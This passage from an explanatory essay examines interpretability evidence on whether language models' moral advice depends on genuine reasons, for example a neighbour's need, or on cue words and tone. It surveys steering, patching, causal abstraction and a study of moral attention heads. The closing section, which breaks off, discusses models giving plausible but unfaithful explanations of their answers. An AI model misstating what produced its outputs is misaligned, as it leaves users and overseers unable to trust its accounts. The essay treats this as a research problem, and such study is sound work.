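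Yu and colleagues then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They hadn't used these posts to compute the directions. In the seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than comparison posts did, but the separation was modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest results, a post about a foundation outscored a comparison post about 66% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the median across models was 56%. These figures come from the layer that separated the posts best in each case, so a typical layer would do worse. In a third of the layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, comparison posts tended to score higher.

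The researchers measured the effect of steering by having the models rate statements from a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. They added each direction at seven strengths, from minus a fifth to plus a fifth of the hidden state's usual length, and fitted a line to the change in the average rating. For each combination of model and foundation, they chose the layer with the largest effect among those where the line rose and fitted well. They found such a layer for 68 of the 70 combinations.

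Most of the illustrated changes were small. Judging by the slopes, the strongest steering raised the rating in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.1 points in the base version and 0.3 in the instruction-tuned version. In Mistral-7B, the corresponding increases were about 0.03 and 0.5. In the Qwen models, instruction tuning instead made steering two to four times weaker.

Steering at these strengths did little damage to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. But the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model scored only 26% before any steering, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test couldn't have detected much damage to that model.

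The result of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds. A small push in almost any direction produces a change roughly proportional to the push, and that change will often be upward. An arbitrary direction might well pass the same filter in at least one of the dozens of layers. Yu and colleagues don't report a test with random directions, which would show how often this happens.

There is also little evidence that the effects are specific. The reported results show how each direction changed the rating for its matching foundation, but not how it changed the other four ratings. Some spillover seems likely. None of the 14 models separated loyalty posts from authority posts well, so pushing a model towards loyalty may also raise its authority ratings.

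A test with a different questionnaire gives somewhat better evidence. Yu and colleagues computed a direction from authority to care and steered the models along it as the models answered questions about general values. Psychological theory predicts that this will raise scores for values such as benevolence and lower scores for values such as conformity. The change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%), but the cases are not independent, because two of the six outcomes are broad scores that include the other four. A similar prediction about political views held in only 4 of the 14 models.

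The researchers also steered four models with sparse autoencoder features, using the ten whose directions were closest to each foundation's direction. These features had a larger effect than the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. Because the researchers chose the features by their similarity to the original direction, this is a variation on the first experiment and adds little independent support.

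Yu and colleagues show that adding one of these directions can shift how a model rates general statements about morality. That is narrower than their conclusion that the directions control moral behaviour. Someone who asks about an elderly neighbour isn't asking for such a rating, and the model may not use the care direction to answer.

### A small model of Moral Machine dilemmas

Researchers can examine a much smaller model more thoroughly. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer model with about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Its only input is the number of characters of each of 23 types, such as "man", "doctor" and "criminal", in each of two outcomes. The model matched people's choices in 77% of scenarios outside its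 training data. Goel and colleagues don't compare this with a simple rule such as always sparing the larger group, so it is hard to tell how much the model learned beyond comparing group sizes.

They first measured how each type of character affected the choice across 20,000 artificial scenarios. A pregnant woman made the model about 12 percentage points more likely to favour an outcome, and a criminal made it 10 points less likely. An old woman lowered the probability by 6 points and a homeless person by 4.

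Goel and colleagues next looked for the layers responsible for these biases. Attention in the first layer correlated with the bias against criminals, and attention in the second with the preference for humans over animals. They infer that the model registers criminal status early and compares species later. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and they didn't intervene on either layer to confirm it.

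The researchers did intervene in the next experiment. They gave each type of character a weight based on the model's choices, then worked out which outcome the weights favoured in each scenario. A simple classifier could predict this outcome with about 95% accuracy from 45 of the 256 units in the second layer's small network. When the researchers ablated those units, the model's agreement with the weights fell from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always naming the more common answer would give 77.7% agreement, so the ablation removed about 8.3% of the model's margin over that baseline. Ablating 45 randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

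These units therefore contain nearly all the information the researchers were looking for, yet the model works almost as well without them. The same information may be available elsewhere in the model, or most of the decision may not depend on these units. This is a reason for caution about probes, because the 95% reading did not indicate how small the effect of ablation would be.

The study provides little evidence about virtue-related reasons. The model receives "old woman" with no indication of whether she needs anything, so it cannot respond to her need. It also has no wording to respond to instead. Its 23 categories are convenient for testing methods, but a language model has the more difficult task of working out who needs help from ordinary sentences.

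### Testing a whole chain of steps

Ablation and patching usually test one state at a time. Causal abstraction tests whether a network goes through a series of steps, like those of a person who notices that the neighbour can't manage, judges that helping would be good, and then recommends carrying the bags. Geiger and colleagues developed the method in papers including *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

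The researcher begins by writing her hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others:

need → favourable judgment → advice

Each variable is 1 or 0, and each takes its value from the one before it. She then matches the variables to parts of the network. For example, she might match need to a direction in layer 10 and favourable judgment to a direction in layer 18.

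To test the match, she runs the model on a message about a neighbour who can manage her bags, but replaces one of these states with the corresponding state from a message about a neighbour who can't. She makes the same change to the small causal model and checks whether the two give the same advice. She repeats this with many pairs of messages and scores the match by the proportion of swaps on which they agree. The strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires agreement for every input and every intervention, so a finite test can only estimate how close the match is.

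The method is most useful for comparing hypotheses. The table shows what three hypotheses predict for the neighbour who can manage. The last column shows their predictions when the researcher copies in the need state but holds the judgment state at its original value.

| Hypothesis | Copy need | Copy judgment | Copy need, hold judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need affects the advice only through the judgment | Carry the bags | Carry the bags | Leave her to it |
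| Need affects the advice directly, and the judgment has no effect on it | Carry the bags | Leave her to it | Carry the bags |
| Need affects the advice both ways, and either is enough | Carry the bags | Carry the bags | Carry the bags |

Ordinary patching of the need state alone gives the same result on all three hypotheses, so it couldn't distinguish them. The differences matter to the debate about moral worth. Arpaly could give credit on any of the three, because need produces the advice in each. If the judgment is that helping is right, Sliwa would want that judgment to contribute to the advice, and so wouldn't give credit on the hypothesis where it has no effect.

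Nobody knows in advance which direction in the model's activations corresponds to need. Researchers often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping the activations' values along it between inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

### Can the intervention create the effect?

Steering may put a model into a state that no real message would produce. Any change in its advice may then show only how the model behaves when disturbed. Yu and colleagues partly address this by limiting how strongly they steer and checking that the model keeps its general abilities. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out a further advantage of patching, which is that it inserts values that actually arise in the network.

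That reply works better for whole states than for parts. In the earlier example, patching one direction produced the state (0.32, 2.26). The state's score on v came from one message and the rest of the state came from another, and perhaps no message would produce that combination.

Makelov and colleagues show how such a combination can mislead. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as:

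output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Let x be 1 if the neighbour needs help and 0 if she doesn't, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The output always equals x, and x affects it only through h₃. Suppose a researcher patches from the message where she needs help into the one where she doesn't, along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as when the neighbour needs help.

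The researcher seems to have found where the network stores need, yet h₃ is still 0. Although h₁ differs between the messages, it can't affect the output. Changing h₂ can affect the output, but h₂ is always 0 in normal operation. The patch worked because it mixed the two, so the difference in h₁ activated h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Copying all the activity from one layer's small network increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Patching a single learned direction within that activity reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. If the direction carried the information, removing that part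 should have made almost no difference. A direction learned in the hidden state itself did much better, with the reduction dropping only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy example are somewhat artificial, because describing the same three numbers with different axes would make the misleading direction the genuine one. They think this argument is less convincing for real networks, where the new axes would have to mix activity from different components.

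Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how a part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. Training a direction to produce the largest possible effect tends to select such a part. When a small Qwen model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, patching a learned direction moved its answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it.

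A researcher who has learned a direction for need should therefore also patch the whole hidden state at the same place. If patching the whole state raises the score for "help" from 0.2 to 0.5 and patching the direction raises it to 0.7, the larger number isn't better evidence. Yu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they computed their directions from the scenarios without looking at the output, though they chose layers by the size of the effect.

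### Several explanations may pass the same tests

Even a genuine effect can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on simple logical functions. They found that different parts of the same network could each seem to account for its behaviour, and that a single part could fit several incompatible descriptions of what it computes.

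The shopping messages can produce the same ambiguity. In all of them, helping is good advice exactly when the neighbour needs help, so a state that a researcher labels "need" would pass the same swap tests if it stood for "helping is good". She could separate the two by adding the case of the elderly man who wants help emptying his sister's bank account. Helping him would be wrong, so a state for need and a state for a favourable judgment should respond differently. Other labels would still fit the results, and she might never eliminate them all.

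How much this matters depends on what she wants to know. If the advice depends on whether the neighbour can manage in every surviving explanation, she has good evidence that the model responds to need, even if she can't settle on one account of the steps. If the advice depends on the word "can't" in one of those explanations, she still doesn't know whether the model responds to need or to the word.

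Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic problem for causal abstraction. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can map any neural network to any algorithm if they place no limits on the mapping. Like a powerful probe, a sufficiently complicated mapping could itself compute whether the neighbour needs help. The network would then appear to follow the hypothesis even if it did not compute this.

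The usual solution is to allow only linear mappings, such as a single direction. But this assumes that models store information in linear form, and a model could respond to need without storing it that way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction isn't enough without some assumption about how models encode information. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the same group's observation that even a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping had learned part of the task. A researcher can guard against this by testing the mapping on new kinds of message and on an untrained copy of the network. A high score on the untrained copy would show that the mapping was supplying the answer.

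### The right cause in the wrong way

Even if all these tests succeed, and a state that represents the neighbour's need causes the advice to carry her bags, her need still might not be the reason for that advice. Philosophers of action have a similar problem with deviant causal chains, in which a person's reason causes their action but not in the right way.

Donald Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused him to let go and would have been reasons to do it, but he didn't let go for those reasons.

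A language model could have a comparable fault if a state representing need activated a state for distress, which made the model agree with whatever the user proposed. If a user asked whether to help a neighbour who can't get her shopping up the stairs, the model would agree. Ablating the need state would remove the advice, and patching it in from another message would restore the advice. But if the user had proposed filming her struggle for a joke, the need state would have made the model more likely to agree to that too. The need state therefore causes the advice without functioning as a reason to help her.

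Many philosophers respond that a reason must guide an action as well as cause it, so that the action would change suitably if the reason were different. The climber's nerves don't guide his hand in this way, because his fingers would have done the same thing even if he'd had a less dangerous way to get rid of the weight. Philosophers don't agree on exactly what guidance requires, but the idea suggests useful tests. A researcher could keep the neighbour's need the same and replace the user's proposal with the joke. The researcher could also keep the original proposal and change what the neighbour needs, from someone to carry her bags to someone to sit with her after a fall. If need guides the advice, the model should reject the joke in the first test and, in the second, suggest staying with the neighbour rather than just taking her shopping upstairs.

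Causal abstraction can help here because a researcher can include the intermediate steps in her hypothesis. In the faulty model, the advice would depend on the distress state and the user's proposal, and swapping the supposed judgment about helping would not change the advice. But the method can only test the chains of steps she has thought of, and she has to decide which of them would count as acting for a reason.

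## Telling moral content from general evaluation and from cue words

A part of a model can change a moral verdict without being specific to morality. For example, a language model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with either "justified" or "wrong". The sentence has moral content, it calls for a judgment of what someone did, and it contains the word "morally". If a researcher patches one attention head and the answer changes, the head could be responding to any of these.

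The three possibilities lead to different predictions. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed experiments to tell the possibilities apart.

| What the head responds to | Moral phrases compared with phrases judged by other norms | When "morally" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | The head matters more for moral phrases | It still matters more for moral phrases |
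| Judgment by any norm | The head matters equally for both, and less for plain descriptions | Nothing changes |
| The word "morally" | The head matters equally for any phrase before the word | The head stops mattering |

### The phrases and prompts

To separate moral content from general evaluation, Liga and colleagues used phrases that people judge by four non-moral standards: prudence (the agent's own interests), etiquette, aesthetics, and epistemic quality (how good someone's evidence or reasoning is). They also wrote descriptive pairs, which compare a better and a worse state of affairs without judging anyone's conduct.

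| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
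| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

These 227 minimal pairs were kept from a set of 242 that five annotators rated without knowing which kind each was meant to be. A pair was kept only if at least four annotators picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended type of standard. The annotators also rated, from 0 to 3, how far each difference was a moral matter. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs for the other four norms averaged 0.2.

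Each phrase came after two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. The prompt then ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The researchers added up the probabilities that the model gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving words:

S = P(approving words) − P(disapproving words)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to approving words and 10% to disapproving words after the phrase about comforting the child, so S is 0.6. If it assigns them 20% and 50% after the phrase about mocking the child, S is −0.3. The difference of 0.9 measures how much more the model favors approving over disapproving words after the comforting phrase than after the mocking one.

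Liga and colleagues ran this on 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were their instruction-tuned versions. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses, their main analyses and how they would interpret each possible result.

### How a component can look more moral than it is

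They had already searched each model for promising heads, using 73 older moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. They patched one head at a time, copying its output from the better version into the worse one, and picked the ten heads whose effects on moral and control pairs differed most. They call these the located heads. The search also showed three ways a study like this can go wrong.

By raw effects, almost every head looked moral. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the controls. But the average effect across all heads was also 2.25 times as large, so the test was mostly picking up a difference between the two sets of prompts. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, using the same ending and the same answer words, that ratio fell to 1.03. They therefore switched from raw effects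 to shares:

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

If a head has an effect of 0.2 out of a total of 1.0 on a control pair and 0.4 out of 2.0 on a moral pair, its raw effect doubles but its share stays at 20%.

Controls that end differently from the moral phrases cause a similar problem. In the older prompts, moral phrases ended in "is morally" and most neutral ones ended in "is typically". Sparse autoencoder features that separated the two sets looked like detectors of moral content until the researchers swapped the endings. The table gives the average activation of 91 such features in the smallest Llama model.

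| Phrase | Neutral ending, usually "typically" | Ending in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |

Most of the difference between 0.150 and 0.001 on the original prompts comes from the last word, so comparing those prompts alone does not show that the features respond to moral content.

The last problem is testing a component on the same examples used to select it. On the older pairs, the top head in the smallest Llama model had a share 2.43 times as large for moral phrases as for phrases about other norms. On the new pairs, this ratio averaged 1.12 across the top heads of all 14 models, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.26. Selection alone would produce a drop, but some of this drop may have other causes, since the older pairs were less closely matched.

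Testing on new examples doesn't remove every effect of selection. Each head's share of the work differs slightly between any two sets of phrases, so heads chosen on moral phrases may have a slightly larger share on other moral phrases even if they don't respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues checked this by running the selection in both directions. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had 1.04 times as large a share on the other moral pairs as on the pairs for other norms. Ten heads chosen on half of the pairs for other norms had 1.01 times as large a share on the other half as on the moral pairs. Without the word, the figures were 0.99 and 1.12. So heads chosen on moral phrases were no more specialised than heads chosen on phrases for other norms.

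### What the attention heads respond to

The main test divides the located heads' average share on one kind of pair by their average share on another, then averages the ratio over the models. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both. The first row of the table has 97.5% intervals and the others have 95% intervals.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral / other norms | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
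| Other norms / descriptions of things | 1.19 (1.13 to 1.26) | 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) |
| Other norms / good or bad luck for a person | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) |
| Good or bad luck for a person / descriptions of things | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) | 1.22 (1.11 to 1.32) |

Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference. Both intervals in the first row fall within that range, although without "morally" the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. They mattered slightly more for moral pairs when the prompt ended in "is morally" but left out the two opening sentences, with a ratio of 1.12 (1.05 to 1.18). Much of that preference seems to come from having any cue word, because "socially" in the same position gave 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14).

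Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they aren't just responding to that word either.

The last two rows come from a later test. The descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, while the other pairs were about people doing something. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally", the heads mattered as much for these pairs as for those about rudeness or carelessness, though losing a raffle breaks no norm. With "morally", the new pairs fell about halfway between the other two kinds. So the heads seem to take part in judging almost anything as good or bad, and somewhat more when a person is involved.

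Patching shows that a head can change an answer, so the researchers also used ablation to test whether the models' preference for the better version depends on these heads. They replaced the output of each of the ten heads with its average over many prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the preference shrank by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without the word, it shrank by 18% and 21%. Ablating ten random heads reduced it by about 1% on average. In 10 of the 14 models, ablating the located heads reduced the preference on moral pairs more than ablating any of 20 random sets did. In two of the small models, ablating some of the random sets eliminated the preference.

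The located heads also matter for sentences that Liga and colleagues didn't write. They used 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable and half unacceptable. Ablating the heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference in average score between the two halves, while ablating random heads removed 1 to 3%. But the scores still mostly separated the halves. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. All the scenarios are about morality, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to it.

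The results are less consistent when a model chooses between the two versions of a pair, shown as options A and B, instead of answering in evaluative words. Ablating the heads removed a median of 24% of the preference on moral pairs, against 5% for random heads, but it removed more than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. This matters for the shopping question because advice to carry the bags is closer to choosing an option than to calling something good.

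There are other reasons not to apply these findings directly to a chatbot. The main tests use short English phrases, and even the instruction-tuned models received them as plain text to continue, without the chat format they were trained on. A model with 14 billion parameters is small by current standards. A Claude model drafted the candidate phrases, although the human ratings and the close matching within each pair reduce the risk that its style explains the results. The language models that checked the raffle pairs were more lenient than the human annotators. The study is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

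### What the sparse autoencoder features respond to

Liga and colleagues tested the new pairs using 14 sparse autoencoders covering seven of the models. The features that had separated moral from neutral prompts in the earlier search again responded mostly to the word at the end. On descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", they reached 70 to 99% of their activation on moral phrases with the same ending. On moral phrases without "morally", their activation fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

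In the ten autoencoders from deeper layers, the ending "ethically" produced a median of 79% of the activation that "morally" did, compared with 50% for "socially" and 31% for "logically". Moving the cue to the front, as in "Morally speaking, comforting a crying child is", left 18%, hardly more than the 16% with no cue. So the features respond mainly to the word at which the researchers measured activation, and most strongly when that word is a moral one.

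This is good evidence about what those features are, but weak evidence about what the models lack. An autoencoder can approximate two hidden states fairly well and still miss the small difference between them. To measure this, the researchers compared the true difference d between the states for the two versions of a pair with the difference d̂ between their reconstructions:

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

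A value of 1 means the autoencoder captures the whole difference, and a value below 0 means it does worse than showing no difference. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders scored below 0, so they could easily have missed something that matters morally.

A new search found some features that separate moral phrases from phrases about other norms. Any two groups of phrases will differ in a few features, so the researchers compared this count with the number of features that separate two of the non-moral standards from the other two. The moral count was higher in 12 of the 14 autoencoders when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't. Part of the reason may be that "morally" fits moral phrases better than phrases about hedges or tents.

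### Do the models register which standard applies?

The located heads matter equally for every standard, but the models contain information about which standard applies to a phrase. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". The model's top choice among the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

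A classifier could identify the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the located heads alone, even when the prompt contained no cue word. The same was true of ten heads chosen at random, so the information is widespread, and finding it in a head is weak evidence of what that head does.

Liga and colleagues tested whether a direction that stands for moral matters affects the verdict. They found the direction with a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a hidden state would lead to if the remaining layers behaved linearly. This direction makes moral words more likely, compared with words for the other standards. In the eight smallest models, they removed it or swapped it for the safety direction. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and on the other pairs by less or not at all. The effect is small, but it can't come from picking a direction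 that happened to work on the test pairs, because they computed the direction from words like "morality" and not from the pairs.

A set of pairs that the researchers call twins comes closest to testing the kind of reason a virtuous person would have. In one pair, the first phrase describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the second describes driving off without fastening your own. The scenario and the fault are the same, but the first puts someone else at risk. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the phrase about someone else in about 90% of the twins. The models' answers also reflected the difference to some extent. The 14 models were each tested with and without "morally", and in 11 of these 28 cases the preference for the better version was stronger when someone else was at risk. It was weaker in none.

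The researchers had more trouble finding the parts responsible. In four Llama models, they had found a few hundred neurons (units in the small networks that process each position) whose ablation weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and hardly affected other verdicts. On the twins, these neurons mostly did not distinguish the child's seatbelt from the driver's. In the smallest Llama model, ablating them weakened the preference by 5.9% for the phrases about others and 5.4% for the phrases about oneself. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation that moral phrases describe, regardless of who is in danger.

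### Does shared machinery rule out a moral reason?

A sceptic could argue that these results leave little room for a distinct moral reason. If the same heads contribute to condemning both mocking a child and hacking a hedge, showing that they produced a verdict is no evidence that the child's distress influenced it. The parts that seem specific to morality account for only a few per cent. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues more broadly that interpretability can find causal links inside smaller models but cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

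A sceptic could also use the raffle pairs to argue that the located heads could be passing on little more than the tone of the words. "Winning" and "comforting" sound pleasant, while "losing" and "mocking" don't. A model could then recommend carrying the neighbour's bags because helping sounds nice, even with no moral cue word in the message.

The opposing view is that a shared mechanism can still respond to different things. A head's share of the effect measures how much the verdict depends on that head, not what information it carries. The same heads may receive information about a child's distress in one case and a ruined hedge in another, and produce the verdict "bad" in both.

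Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Elliot Turiel and his collaborators found that young children react very differently to one child hitting another than to someone wearing pajamas to school (*The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Turiel concluded that moral transgressions, which involve things like harm and injustice, form a distinct category. Jonathan Haidt instead treats most moral judgments as quick intuitions that people justify afterwards. Liga and colleagues group his account with those that treat moral judgment as one use of a broader ability to evaluate. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) propose a mental system that stores norms and motivates people to comply with them, but leave open whether and how moral norms differ from other norms.

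An experiment in Nichols's *Norms with feeling* (2002) suggests how a general mechanism could produce Turiel's result. People distinguished disgusting behaviour, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral wrongs. Nichols argues that the distinction depends on knowing which actions are prohibited and on an emotional response to some of them. If he is right, children may treat hitting as special because it upsets them, without having a separate faculty for morality. The philosopher Sackris goes further, arguing that no distinctive mental process produces moral judgment.

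Even if people judge theft and bad manners with the same faculty, that wouldn't show that a kind person doesn't really respond to suffering. Shared machinery in a language model wouldn't show this about the model either. But Sripada and Stich's system deals with norms, whereas the located heads matter almost as much for a lost raffle. The heads therefore look more like a general sense of good and bad than a faculty for norms, and such a sense could depend on tone alone.

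For virtue-related reasons, the sceptic's argument from shared machinery is easier to answer than the argument from tone. Williams's generous person acts because someone needs help, and doesn't have to think of this as a moral matter, so a model could respond to need without any parts reserved for morality. On tone, Liga and colleagues also tested 73 pairs that differ only in a neutral word, such as "with" or "without", but they examined neurons rather than the located heads. The neurons still had a specifically moral effect in only two models.

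The twins come closer to answering the question, but they vary who suffers the harm, so they compare a moral standard with a prudential one. A virtue-related reason is more specific than a moral standard. Helping someone in need and keeping a promise are both moral matters, but a generous person responds to the need and a faithful person to the promise.

### A proposed test: the same advice for different reasons

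An experiment could separate these reasons by keeping the right advice the same and changing which consideration supports it. The design below is an original proposal that extends the methods of Liga and colleagues, and it has no results yet.

Every message would use the same template, with a choice of wording in four places:

My neighbour has four bags of shopping at the foot of the stairs, and I'm late for lunch. She (can't / can) lift them. I (promised / never promised) to carry them. She (pays / never pays) people who carry her shopping. My boss, who admires helpful people, (is / isn't) watching. Should I carry them up?

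Each message has four sentences, about her need, the promise, the reward and the user's reputation, and exactly one of them supports carrying the bags. All four topics appear every time, so the mention of a boss or money can't reveal which one supports helping. The researcher would also reorder the sentences and reword them, for example by replacing "she is unable to lift them" with "the bags are too heavy for her". The user is late for lunch, which gives them some reason not to help. Without that reason, many models would recommend helping regardless of the rest of the message.

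Before the main test, the researcher would need annotators to confirm that carrying the bags is reasonable in each message and to name the consideration that makes it so. The researcher would then keep only sets of messages for which the model recommends carrying the bags with about the same probability, perhaps 75 to 85%, whichever consideration is present, and below 25% when none is. Otherwise, a state that seemed to represent need might just reflect a more confident recommendation.

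Next she would use half of the situations to look for a state that might represent need. She would test it on the other half, which might involve a broken boiler or an evening alone in hospital. She would also search for a reward state in the same way, to see how specialised a state looks when she selects it for something other than need.

She could then ablate the need state and see which advice weakens. Patching is harder than usual here because the model recommends carrying the bags in both messages, so copying the state from the need message into the reward message wouldn't change its advice. To get around this, she would add a sentence cancelling the original consideration just before the question. In the reward message, she might write that the neighbour isn't paying today. Without the patch, the model should now advise leaving the bags. With it, the model should still recommend carrying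 them if the copied state stands for need, because the neighbour's need doesn't depend on the payment.

| What the state stands for | Ablating it weakens the advice in | Copied into a reward message, payment cancelled | Copied into a promise message, promise cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's need | Need messages only | Carry | Carry |
| Moral claims in general | Need and promise messages | Carry | Leave |
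| Anything that favours helping | All four kinds | Leave | Leave |
| The word "unable" | Messages containing the word | Carry only if the source message contains the word | Carry only if the source message contains the word |

There are entries for "leave" because copying a state can't change anything if the two messages already share it. A state for moral claims in general would be just as active for the promise as for the need, so copying it into the promise message would add nothing, and cancelling the promise would have its usual effect.

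The cancelling sentences also help to test whether a model is responding to tone, without any patching. Suppose a message about need adds that the neighbour can lift the bags after all. This is good news, but it removes the reason to help, so a model that responds to need should stop recommending help, while one that responds to pleasant wording should recommend it at least as strongly as before. A message saying that the payment is off wouldn't distinguish the two models, because it sounds disappointing and also removes the reason to help.

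The design could also test whether there is one faculty with different inputs. The researcher would copy the need state into the reward message with the payment cancelled, while holding the shared evaluation heads at their original outputs. If the advice went back to "leave", the need state would be affecting the advice through the same heads that help to judge hedges and raffles. The model would then have shared evaluation heads and a state specific to need, which is roughly what defenders of a general faculty suppose about people.

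Finding no such state would be less informative, since the model might track need through several states or have backup components.

Real messages also rarely offer just one reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as an obstacle to measuring moral competence, which depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. The researcher could therefore add messages in which the neighbour needs help and also pays for it. If the need is enough to support the advice to help, the model should still give that advice when the payment is cancelled. If it recommends going to lunch instead, its earlier advice depended on the payment, much as the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper depended on his wish for a good reputation.

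## Comparing the reasons a model states with its internal states

Someone who gets the advice to carry the neighbour's bags can ask the model why, and it will probably answer that the neighbour can't manage them herself. The model produces that answer token by token, as it did the advice. Many models also produce a chain of thought this way, writing out reasoning before they answer. To find out whether the answer or the chain of thought describes what the advice depended on, researchers have to compare it with the model's behaviour in other cases or with its hidden states.

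### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A faithful explanation states the reason that actually produced the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness similarly, as whether the explanation accurately reflects the process behind a prediction. A plausible explanation gives a reason that a reader would accept as a good one for the output. "Because she can't lift them" is a plausible reason for carrying the bags whatever produced the advice, but it is unfaithful if the model responded only to the word "elderly". The faithful explanation would then be "because your message contains the word 'elderly'", which most users would find bizarre.

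Language models are good at producing plausible moral arguments. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the main ethical theories. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. All twelve models scored higher when given the conclusion, by an average of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone justifying a verdict after the fact also works from a conclusion to premises that support it. On questions that asked for a conclusion, removing the source passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these famous arguments. The model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human rater, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

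For some purposes, a plausible explanation is enough. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models as assistants that help people think through moral problems, and points out that the validity of ethical reasoning doesn't depend on where it came from. A user who wants considerations to weigh can use a good argument even if it didn't influence the model's verdict, but she can't use it to predict what the model will advise about the next neighbour.

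When a model's explanation doesn't match its choice, the explanation may not be faithful. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the two in 13 models, using stages of moral development. Some models gave justifications typical of a high stage for choices typical of a low one. But a match wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a model can fit a justification to a choice it has already made.

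### Planting an influence

The standard test of faithfulness avoids having to know everything that produced an answer. It adds one influence and looks for that:

1. The researcher asks a question and records the model's answer.
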